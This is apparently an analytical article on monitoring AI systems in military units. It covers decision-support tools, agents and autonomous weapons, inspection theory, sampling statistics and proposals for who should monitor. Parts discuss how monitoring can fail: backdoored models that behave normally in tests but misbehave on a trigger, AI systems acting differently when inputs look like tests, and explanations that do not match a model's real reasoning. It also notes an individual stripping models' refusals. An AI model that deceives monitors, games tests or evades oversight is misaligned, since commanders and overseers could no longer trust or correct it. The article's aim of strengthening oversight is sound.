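# Monitoring AI systems deployed in military units

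## The systems, the people around them and what monitoring means

Monitoring a deployed AI system means watching the system and how people use it after a military unit has put it to work. It includes checking inputs and outputs, noticing when performance changes, and reporting problems, correcting them or stopping the system when something goes wrong. A monitor is the person or program that does this. A software monitor is a program that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alarm or blocks them. An embedded monitor is a person who monitors the system from inside the unit.

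Much of the public detail comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has spread AI through its daily staff work since late 2025.

### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends options but leaves the decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the company Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

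*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how targeting might work with an advanced system. Analysts ask it for targets in their area. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, and gives each entry a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every decision, but the software shapes the options they choose from.

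An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the leader of a Pentagon team says that soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division helped the team build an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. An agent's work is harder to check than a single recommendation because an early mistake can carry through every later step and may not be visible in the finished product.

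Some weapons select their own targets. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The US Navy's Phalanx gun is an old example. In automatic mode, its radar finds and tracks an incoming missile, and the gun fires without a further command. The directive's 2012 version put the word "human" before "operator", and the 2023 revision dropped it, though Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text still defines an operator as a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapon" means.

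Weapons of this sort will probably become more common. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work toward a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army wants to field "autonomous fires" ("fires" is the military word for artillery and missile attack) by fiscal year 2028.

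The three kinds overlap. A decision-support platform can run agents, and a list of recommended targets can feed a weapon that carries out the remaining steps of the attack.

### How many people use them

GenAI.mil is the US military's general AI platform, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added around the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that the platform had passed one million unique users two months after launch. In September 2026 a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly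 every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

The official figures are hard to reconcile. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026), three times Mazol's later figure for daily users. Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in, since the Pentagon's AI office said that month that 1.6 million people had used the platform at least once. In late September Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than the all-time total Mazol had given days earlier. All of these counts come from the department itself, and the most cautious is half a million regular users.

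Much of this is office work, and so far it runs on an unclassified network, though Mazol said the department will also put frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) on its secret and top secret networks. For monitoring, the number of agents matters more than the number of users. An official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that staff built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. By June, the AI office (since renamed the Super Intelligence Office) put the number at "hundreds of thousands" (CDAO, 2026). If that means roughly 300,000, assigning one person to monitor each agent would take a tenth of the department's workforce. Many of these agents are presumably small, and some must be idle, but there are still too many for a person to watch each one.

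### Operator, commander, supplier, monitor

The operator uses the system to do the unit's work. The commander is responsible for the unit and for what it does with the system's output. The supplier is the company that builds, hosts or maintains the system. The monitor watches the system and its use.

In the targeting example above, the analyst is the operator, the officer who authorizes the strike is the commander, and the lawyer advises on the strike. A company such as Palantir would be the supplier. Nobody in the example is a monitor. The analyst, officer and lawyer are all looking at the target, and none of them has the job of checking whether the system's estimates of civilian damage have been too low all month.

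One person can hold two of these roles, and in a small unit that may be unavoidable. An operator who notices that a tool keeps misreading one type of truck and tells the rest of the section is doing some monitoring. But operators have the least time to check the tool when the work is most urgent, which is also when a fault does the most damage.

A Marine Corps message of October 2026 describes Maven as government-owned but contractor-operated, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which summarizes reporting by the news site DefenseScoop. A company therefore helps run the software that Marines depend on. The message also tells commands to name an "implementation lead" for Maven, whose reported duties are coordination and support while the system spreads, not monitoring.

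### Approving an output and monitoring a system

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop can intervene but the system acts without waiting for approval. The strike options in the example need a human in the loop. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop at most, because a missile may arrive before anyone could approve the shot. For that reason, the 2012 text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 allowed human-supervised weapons to select targets when defending crewed bases and platforms against urgent or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets.

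CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Horowitz, who had been the official in charge of the directive, argued in 2025 that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

Both phrases describe a person's relation to one action at a time and don't specify whether anyone is tracking the system's performance over weeks. In a hypothetical case, a tool mislabels 5% of the vehicles it flags, and the rate rises to 15% after the enemy changes its camouflage. An officer who reviews 20 flags in a shift should expect one error before the change and three after it. Chance can easily hide this difference, because even at the higher rate the officer would see two or fewer errors in about 40% of shifts.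 Over 600 flags in a month, the expected counts are 30 and 90, which makes the change obvious.

The example also assumes that the officer catches every error on sight. Real reviewers miss some, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The error rate can be known only if someone finds out afterwards which flags were right and keeps a tally. A monitor can do very little without this tally, although an approver has little use for it in the minute before a decision.

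The approver therefore needs the evidence for the current target, while the monitor needs past outputs, what became of them, and which software version produced each one. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, proposes attaching the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation. Her main purpose is to let commanders and investigators reconstruct a decision later, but a monitor could use the same data to spot a trend before anyone needs an investigation.

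Army Cyber Command says it both keeps a human in the loop for all of its AI agents' work and has human teams check on the agents daily, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

### Where a monitor can sit, and what a monitor may do

A monitor can be part of the unit's own chain of command, for instance a staff officer who reports to the commander. This monitor knows the mission and can ask the operator in person what happened. The weakness is that the monitor reports problems with the system first to the commander, who may need to use the system that night.

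A monitor can instead work in the unit but answer to a separate office. Technical specialists who build AI systems already work in units on roughly these terms. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, whose members embed with units, built the agent for the 101st Airborne from a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. A monitor embedded in the same way would see the unit's daily work, but the unit might not speak as freely to a monitor as it does to a builder.

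Other monitors work at a distance, from a headquarters or agency that reads the records of many units. New Pentagon guidance provides for this in one narrow field, AI tools that help write software. Since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the services that developers use must let designated authorities audit and monitor that use, and software teams must record the models and versions they use. A distant monitor can compare units and find a fault that looks like bad luck in any one of them, but cannot detect anything missing from the records.

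Finally, the supplier can do the monitoring. It knows its own software best and may see the same fault at several customers. But it has a commercial interest in the product, and secrecy rules may keep it from learning what happened after the system made a recommendation.

A software monitor can run in any of these places, so the thing to ask about it is who receives the alarm.

Position alone does not settle what a monitor can do. Four powers matter, and a monitor may hold any combination of them:

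- To see. The monitor has access to the system's inputs, outputs and logs, and to the people who use it.
- To advise. The monitor can tell the operator or the commander that an output, or a whole class of outputs, looks unreliable. They are free to ignore the advice.
- To stop. The monitor can suspend an action or the whole system without first getting the commander's consent. This is stop authority.
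- To report outside the unit. The monitor can take a problem to someone other than the commander. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has this power in mind when it suggests that officers in units report AI incidents to a higher authority, much as the services already report accidents.

The guidance on coding tools lets distant authorities see the tools' records, but MeriTalk's account of it doesn't mention any power to stop the tools. The reverse would be worse, since a monitor who could stop a system but not see its records would have no way of knowing when to stop it. The consequences of stopping a system also vary greatly. Suspending an agent that drafts reports may delay a staff's work by an afternoon, while suspending a ship's missile defense during an attack could result in the loss of the ship.

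### Why testing before deployment does not suffice

Proper testing before fielding catches many faults, but the military still needs to monitor a system once it is in use. Test results hold for the version the testers had, the conditions they tried and the uses they thought of, and all of these change. Drift is a change in a system's performance after deployment caused by changes in the data, surroundings, use or software.

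Monitoring an AI system in war starts with its surroundings. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that combat data is scarce. Exercises help, but Kreps cautions that they can make a tool seem more ready than it is if they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy. The enemy will also try to cause failures, for example by jamming sensors or feeding them false signals.

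Software also changes quickly. Ukrainian developers updated Delta, a battlefield data system, while units were fighting with it, and Kreps reports that new versions arrived in days instead of the months they once would have taken. Some of those updates went beyond minor fixes and added automated target recognition. Retraining an agent may also fix the fault that prompted it but change other behavior that nobody was checking.

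AI systems are also put to uses that no tester considered. Maven began in intelligence work and now also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. During the Iran war of 2026, data scientists on the operations floor of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in two weeks. They aimed to have a first working version of each within 24 hours, and about half are still in use. These figures come from one official who spoke to DefenseScoop, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* repeats them without an independent check. Even if they are somewhat off, a 24-hour target leaves little room for a test program.

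Units also adopt tools without telling anyone. Kreps calls this "shadow" use and compares it to Ukrainian soldiers' reliance on WhatsApp and Telegram, which were convenient but leaked data about who was talking to whom. Ukraine banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024. A tool that never went through acquisition has no test results, and a monitor who only reads official logs will not know it exists.

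Even a thorough test could miss some faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the field. Researchers have produced such models in experiments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that staff who defer to a machine for long enough may lose the skill to do the assessment themselves, and so the ability to notice when the machine is wrong.

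CSET proposes recertifying units repeatedly while they use a system, and sharing performance figures with data scientists and testers as they come in. These measures still depend on the original test as a baseline. In the camouflage example, a monitor who finds a 15% error rate can tell that performance has deteriorated only because someone measured a 5% rate before the tool went into the field.

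## What theory says changes when the monitored agent is an AI system

Most theory about monitoring assumes that those being monitored are people who have their own aims, can hide some of what they do, and want to avoid punishment. Only some of these assumptions hold for an AI system, so only part of the theory applies.

### How monitoring works on people

Economists developed principal–agent theory in the 1960s to describe contracts in which one party, the principal, gives work to another, the agent. An agent in this sense is anyone, human or not, who acts for someone else. The principal lacks the time or knowledge to do the work, so usually can't fully judge how well the agent does it. *More Isn't Always Better*, Harnly's study of the US Air Force's dealings with Congress and the president, describes two problems that follow. Moral hazard comes from hidden actions. For example, a homeowner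 who knows nothing about wiring can't tell whether the electrician followed the code. Adverse selection comes from hidden information, as when an employer hires someone based on a résumé that nobody can fully verify.

*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) applied the theory to the US military, with the civilian government as the principal and the armed forces as the agent. Civilian leaders are far from the battlefield and know less about combat than their officers do, and secrecy rules keep some information from them. In peacetime they can't watch the military do its main job, so they judge it by exercises, which Harnly says give units a reason to aim for the minimum standard.

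In Feaver's terms, the military is "working" when it does what the government wants and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences. Shirking here has little to do with laziness. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003) counts foot-dragging and leaks to the press as shirking, as well as open disobedience. In response, the government can monitor more intrusively, and it can reward or punish, often by granting or removing the autonomy that officers value.

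Whether the military works or shirks depends on how likely the government is to notice shirking and to punish it. According to Owens's summary of Feaver, the military mostly worked during the Cold War even though it often disagreed with civilians, partly because officers remembered that President Truman had fired General MacArthur, a popular hero. In the 1990s civilians monitored intrusively, but the military shirked anyway, because its preferences had moved further from theirs and officers did not expect President Clinton to punish them. Owens wrote in defense of Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, and he treats nearly every leak and complaint of 2003 as shirking, which makes the theory hard to prove wrong. Still, the 1990s case illustrates why detection may achieve little if no punishment follows.

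Samuel Huntington had offered a different account in 1957, arguing that a professional officer corps obeys legitimate civilian authority if civilians leave it alone in military matters. The two accounts are partly compatible. Most soldiers probably follow most rules because they accept them, and monitoring matters for the rules they don't accept. Some governments have trusted professionalism so little that they put their own monitors inside units, as the Soviet Union did with political commissars.

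A principal can also let other people monitor the agent. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On a police patrol, Congress looks for trouble in government agencies by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and a right to challenge decisions in court, and then waits for complaints. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, explains that legislators prefer alarms because other people bear most of the cost and legislators can concentrate on the problems their voters care about.

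The weakness, as Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, is that the people who sound the alarm are those affected by the decisions. They have their own interests, and some faults affect nobody who is in a position to complain. Analysts who waste hours on a targeting tool's false flags will complain about them, but they may never find out if the tool overlooks a real missile launcher. Civilians near a wrongly chosen target know about the error but rarely have a way to reach the unit. A unit that relied on complaints alone would therefore hear mostly about problems that annoyed its own staff, and would need patrols to find the rest.

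### A simple inspection model

Suppose a person gains *b* by breaking a rule. An inspector catches the person with probability *p*, and the person then loses *F*. On average the breach is worth *b* − *pF*, so someone who cares only about the average complies when *pF* > *b*.

With *p* = 0.1, *F* = 20 and *b* = 1, the expected loss is 2 and the gain is 1, so the person complies. The inspector could check less often until *p* fell to 0.05, at which point the expected loss would equal the gain. Leniency has the same effect as less inspection. If a superior lets off half the people the inspector catches, the expected loss falls from 2 to 1 and the penalty no longer deters the breach.

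Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses almost the same model for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers who dodge the fare save its price but risk a fine, so they are indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. A fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 would again give 5%. Avenhaus also models the inspector's incentives. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would cost money and catch no one, so the transport authority would be tempted to cut them, and passengers would start to dodge fares. In equilibrium, the authority checks just often enough to leave passengers indifferent, and some still travel without a ticket.

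False alarms weaken deterrence because people who comply can also lose from an inspection. Avenhaus shows this for arms-control inspections. Using the figures above, suppose the inspector wrongly finds 6% of compliant people in breach and they each lose 20. A person who complies then loses 1.2 on average, while a person who breaks the rule loses 2 but gains 1, for a net loss of 1. Someone who cares only about the average would break the rule.

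The condition *pF* > *b* suggests that a government could save money by catching very few people and punishing them harshly. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that whether this works depends on how offenders feel about risk. He cites statistical studies of seven felonies across US states in which the likelihood of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of the sentence. These correlations are old and concern civilian crime, but they agree with what many judges told him and his contemporaries, and they are a reason not to rely on rare, harsh penalties in a military unit either.

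### Punishment, retraining and withdrawal

*F* has no settled meaning for an AI system, which has no pay, rank or liberty to lose. Instructions saying that errors will lead to shutdown might change the system's outputs, but the theory gives no way to predict by how much or in which direction. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that a principal who wants to change an AI agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to human-style incentives. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly argues that incentives and enforcement might not work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret.

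*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that because developers explicitly train language-model agents to optimize an objective, economists' assumption that an agent maximizes its own payoff may fit them better than it fits people. This is a reasonable point about training, when developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model toward higher scores, but a commander uses the system after training. If a monitor catches a fault then, the model will generally repeat it unless someone retrains it, rewrites its instructions, adds a correction to its memory or takes it out of use.

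Retraining and withdrawal have a clear meaning for an AI system, and neither depends on the system being averse to them. Becker notes that prison reduces crime partly because prisoners can't commit offenses outside while they are locked up. Withdrawing an AI system or cutting its permissions works in the same way. Losing autonomy is a punishment for an officer and may change later behavior, whereas an AI agent that loses access to the target database can't alter it, whatever the agent would otherwise have done.

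Checking a few of a person's actions can deter misconduct in the rest. If a monitor reviews 2% of a clerk's transactions and the penalty for fraud is more than 50 times the gain, fraud doesn't pay on any transaction, including the 98% that nobody reads. An AI system that does not respond to the threat of a penalty makes the same errors whether the monitor reads 2% of its work or none of it. Reviewing its work helps only if the monitor finds a fault and somebody fixes it.

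The monitor's problem therefore looks more like quality control in a factory than like Avenhaus's ticket game. The aim is to limit the harm that the system does before someone finds and corrects a fault. Avenhaus's model of inspections at a nuclear or chemical plant is similar, because the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between the violation and its discovery.

The power to correct an AI system may also be split, since a unit can usually stop using the system but often only the supplier can retrain it. According to most of the literature that Harnly reviews, an agent should gain autonomy when its two principals are divided. Harnly doubts that this always holds, citing cases such as the dispute over retiring the A-10 attack aircraft, in which the Air Force agreed with the president but Congress got its way. A fault in an AI system can go uncorrected even if the system doesn't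 play its principals against each other. The unit may assume that the supplier is dealing with the fault while the supplier waits for a report that the unit never sends.

### Records and replay

Some parts of monitoring become easier when the agent is an AI system, because a unit can have software record every input the agent receives, every action it takes and every tool it uses. Nobody could record a staff officer's day so completely, and few officers would accept it. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that tacit bargaining over how many resources the president commits to a crisis should become more common as new technology lets civilians watch more closely and commanders feel they are losing autonomy. A program that labels vehicles has no comparable bargaining position, though its operators may still object because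 the same records show their work.

A monitor can also replay an AI agent's case. If the agent labeled a truck as a missile launcher after receiving a photograph and an intercepted message, the monitor can run the case again without the message and see whether the label changes. The same test is less reliable with a human officer, who would remember the first decision. Replay requires the unit to have stored the model version, the settings and the inputs. Many models also vary their answers at random, so the monitor may need to run the case several times.

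In the inspection model, a complete log raises *p* for any fault visible in the record. This addresses much of the hidden-action problem but less of the hidden-information problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that even a principal who could observe an agent's internal states could not reliably infer its intent from them. The log may show that an agent did not check a list of protected buildings, but not whether it will do so again.

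Logs can also arrive too late. Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* applies principal–agent theory to Army supply operations under attack, where headquarters can't continuously observe autonomous platforms, especially when the enemy cuts communications. An unmanned supply truck may keep a perfect record of its route, but a monitor can read it only if the truck returns or the link is restored.

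### Reading speed and sampling

An AI agent can act much faster than a person can review its actions. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and 5 of them are faulty. At one minute per action, reading them all would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. A monitor who picks 2% at random reads 100 actions in under two hours. Each fault then has a 98% chance of escaping review, so the monitor finds at least one of the five on only about 10% of days (1 − 0.98⁵).

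A monitor who wants a 95% chance of finding a fault on a given day has to read about 45% of the actions, because the unread share, raised to the fifth power, must equal 0.05, which makes it 55%. Reading those 2,250 actions takes nearly five full-time people. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every fault on sight. If they recognize only half, they need to read about 90% of the actions.

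Light sampling works better over a longer period. If the agent keeps making five errors a day, a monitor who reads 2% of its output has a 95% chance of finding at least one within 30 days. Finding the first error takes about ten days on average, by which time the agent has made around 50. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that formats supply reports, but it would be far too long for one that nominates targets.

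The remedy is to read more of the actions where errors do more harm. Avenhaus mentions a related result from arms control: inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain. If 200 of the agent's 5,000 actions concern a target list, one person can read all 200 in a little over three hours and sample the rest lightly. A software monitor can read all 5,000, but it also makes errors, so somebody has to sample its work.

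Random sampling of single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many actions. If an agent reassigns fuel one truckload at a time, each reassignment may look reasonable, but after 40 of them a battalion can't move. To catch this, the monitor has to sample complete tasks and compare the results with what the commander asked for.

### Clean samples, shared faults and updates

If the monitor checks 100 actions independently and finds no faults, it can conclude only that the fault rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, a standard shortcut that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* independent checks with no faults. A system with a fault rate of *r* passes *n* checks with a probability of (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*.

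If 100 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is 3%, so an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day could still be making almost 150 errors daily. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, or 5 errors a day, the monitor needs about 3,000 checks without an error, which takes a month at 100 checks a day.

Independence is hard to achieve with copies of one AI system. Ten human analysts have different training and habits, so a new kind of camouflage might fool four of them while the other six disagree, and that disagreement is a warning. Ten copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake. Having a second copy check the first adds little if both have the same blind spot.

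Shared faults also tend to occur together. As a simplified example, suppose a certain kind of enemy jamming occurs on one day in twenty, and on those days every copy mislabels everything. The monitor reads 100 actions a day for 30 days and finds no faults, because none of those days had jamming. The chance of this is 21%. Applying the rule of three to the 3,000 checks puts the fault rate below 0.1%, but the long-run rate is 5%, fifty times as high. The monitor has made only 30 independent observations, one for each day, and these show only that faults occur on fewer than about 10% of days.

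The monitor needs checks that cover different weather, terrain, sensors and enemy tactics. More checks on the same quiet days wouldn't help. Someone has to simulate any conditions the unit has not yet met in the field.

Sameness also has a benefit. A monitor who finds a fault in one copy has probably found it in all of them. The supplier can then correct every copy with a single update, whereas 300 analysts with the same bad habit would each need retraining.

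But an update can also change the system's behavior overnight, including behavior that had been fine. People change too, though an officer who has been reliable for ten years rarely changes that quickly. After an update, past checks are weaker evidence, and after a large one it is safest to restart the count of checked actions at zero. If the supplier releases a new version every two weeks, the count restarts each time, and the monitor reads 100 actions a day, the count never passes 1,400. Even with no faults, the monitor could never show that the fault rate is below about 0.2%.

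The unit can recover some of the loss through replay, which means keeping several thousand past cases with known correct answers and running each new version on them before anyone relies on it. This takes computing time instead of weeks of fieldwork. Replay will show whether the new version has become worse at old problems, but not how it handles problems missing from the stored cases.

### Explanations and recognizable tests

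People who monitor others often ask them to explain their actions. An officer's answer may be false or self-serving, but other officers have long experience of judging such answers. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the process that led to the action. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* lists deception and susceptibility to flattery among the behaviors that can make an agent harder to monitor. An explanation can be wrong without either of these, because the model may give the most plausible account of a choice that had another cause.

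If reviewers accept explanations because they sound convincing, *p* is lower for faults that come with a convincing explanation. The monitor can check explanations against other evidence. For example, if an agent cites three intelligence reports, the monitor can check the log to see whether the agent opened them. The monitor can also replay the case without the fact that the agent gave as its main reason. If the recommendation stays the same, that fact was probably not decisive, although another fact may have been enough to support the same recommendation.

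A related problem is that an AI system may behave differently when its inputs look like a test, for instance because the data are unusually tidy or the place names don't exist. This can happen without a plan to deceive, since training may have linked certain behavior to such inputs. Avenhaus describes a similar problem with fare inspections in Munich. The actual figures roughly fit his formula for how often to check, yet the fines recovered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason he gives is that habitual fare-dodgers recognize the inspectors before the inspectors reach them.

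The inspection model then needs two fault rates, one for work that looks like a test and one for everything else. A thousand clean test cases would put the first rate below 0.3% but would not limit the second. If the system behaves well only where it appears to be under inspection, the monitor also faces something like the ticket game again, where behavior depends on the inspector. Theory can't settle how far current AI agents do this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

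Unlike the ticket inspector, the monitor can choose which actions to review after the agent has finished them, so the agent cannot tell from its inputs which ones will be reviewed. This makes reviews of real work drawn from the logs better evidence about field behavior than staged tests, even though the monitor often has to wait to learn the right answers.

The enemy adapts to monitoring too. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) that human oversight gives attackers a new target. An enemy could falsify the data that a monitor sees, flood the monitor with alarms, or bribe or threaten the monitor. An enemy who knows a fixed sampling rule can also exploit it, which is a good reason to keep some of the sampling random.

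Ditz and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer must know enough about the system, be able to affect what it does, control their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Bribes and threats can undermine the last two conditions, as can fatigue and boredom, even without an enemy. The monitor is also an agent in the economist's sense, so someone has to check that the monitoring happens.

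### The system and its operator

What a military unit does depends on both the AI system and the operator who relies on it.

Suppose that a system mislabels 5% of vehicles and its operator catches 80% of the errors. One vehicle in a hundred then goes forward with a wrong label. After some quiet months the operator trusts the system more and catches only 40% of the errors. Three vehicles in a hundred now go forward with wrong labels, although the system is as accurate as before. A monitor who checked only the system's outputs would see no change. The monitor has to watch the system and operator together by recording what the system proposed, what the operator did with it and what turned out to be true.

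The inspection model still applies to the operator, and *b*, *p* and *F* keep their ordinary meaning. An operator who approves a recommendation without opening the evidence saves a few minutes but risks their career. However, the threat of punishment works only on choices. It can discourage an operator from skipping a required check, but it does much less when the operator makes the check and misses the error, which is what automation bias often looks like in experiments.

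Blaming the operator has a similar limit. Devitt (2022) argues that society is likely to punish human operators after an incident, while the people who build and maintain the system may face little accountability. In her account, people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. An operator who has ten seconds to decide and only a confidence score to go on may meet none of these conditions. It makes more sense to penalize operators for skipping a check than for a bad outcome, because they control whether they do the check.

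Operators are the unit's best fire alarm because they see the outputs all day, and Ditz and colleagues describe user reports as an important signal for overseers. An operator who expects punishment for every bad output they approved has a good reason not to report any, which is another, practical reason for restraint.

Logs ease this conflict. With *b* = 1 and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for skipping a check has to exceed 10. If the software records whether the operator opened the evidence and the chance of detection rises to 90%, a penalty just above 1.1 is enough. Some operators will open the evidence without reading it, so the monitor still has to question operators about a few cases. But for most skipped checks, a verbal reprimand from the section chief may be enough, and operators who face only that can report a faulty tool without risking a severe penalty.

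## Proposals for who should monitor: commander, handler or independent officer

Someone has to read the logs, question the operators and judge when a system has become too unreliable to use. Writers on military AI have suggested the unit's commander, a handler who stays with the system from its training onward, reviewers who keep reassessing it after fielding, and an officer who works in the unit but reports to someone other than its commander. Each proposal needs to specify who sees the records, who can stop the system, who is accountable for harm, and what happens when the commander disagrees with the monitor. Because the arguments rest on doctrine, analogy, invented cases and one officer's hobby, they can show which arrangements make sense but not which ones work in practice.

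### The commander

Nichols (2026) makes the most direct case for the commander in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. A US Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of AI agents at home to find and buy underpriced computer hardware, he wants the military to treat agents as subordinates instead of tools. Under the military doctrine of mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose within those limits, even after losing contact. Human subordinates answer for how they use this freedom. An agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind for a court to find, so in his proposal the commander also takes on the agent's share of the responsibility.

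In this scheme an agent has to qualify for each task separately. Nichols cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A single overall score would not show this difference. Qualifying by task takes many trials, though. Six successes in six attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 39%, with 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, a commander needs 59 successes in a row.

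Nichols also wants units to control the models they use. An enemy or a contract dispute can cut off a unit's access to a supplier's servers, and he cites this year's order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. A unit that holds a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, can also examine the model for hidden faults and retrain it. At home, Nichols removes his models' tendency to refuse certain requests, then tests them again because the procedure is imprecise. In the military version, officials from the armed services would test an altered model before releasing it to a unit. If the commander then retrained it, a technical certifying officer in the unit would test it again.

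That last test is a weak point, because the certifying officer would be judging a change that their own commander ordered, possibly in the middle of a mission. The year-long pilot units he proposes would each have ten people, including this officer and a lawyer. Both could object to a plan, but the commander would decide. The units would have to keep records of model versions, orders, tasks generated by agents and every human intervention. They would report up the chain of command and to Congress, so outsiders would see some of the evidence. The pilots would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not involve lethal force.

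The proposal makes it hard for anyone to blame the machine, or a distant office, when something goes wrong. It also avoids disagreement between monitor and commander by making them the same person, but then nobody is well placed to notice when the commander is wrong. Nichols admits that only he audits himself, which is tolerable in his case because he is spending his own money on graphics cards.

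In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They take the older phrase to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. Such control may need a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. Under "meaningful human command", the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the events the machine must report, and the machine works out how to do the job.

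Their fictional example is an unmanned ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the one that best balances speed against concealment. The order requires the vehicle to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message asking for guidance, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once contact returns, when the vehicle is already partway along the detour.

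Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. The decision was probably right, since a long wait could have killed the soldier. It is less reassuring as an example of monitoring, because the duty to consult had no force once the vehicle lost contact, and approval came halfway through the detour, too late for a refusal to prevent it. If the two delays are cumulative, the vehicle ran 9–10% over the planned time, but nobody in the story adds them together. The vehicle also reviews its own mission afterwards.

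Orders could set out in advance what the vehicle should do if it loses contact. Hepworth and colleagues trace the phrase "meaningful human command" to Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives", modeled on patients' advance instructions about their medical care. A directive for this vehicle might allow detours of up to 10% when contact fails, and require it to stop under cover if it needs a longer one. A reviewer could then check the log against the directive instead of judging the decision by whether the soldier survived.

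The degree of human involvement in the story varies with circumstances, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls being "near the loop". The commander keeps ultimate authority throughout and can check the machine's decisions. But Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability on the unit as a whole. That would be a problem after a fatal error, when an investigator has to decide who should have acted differently.

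### The handler

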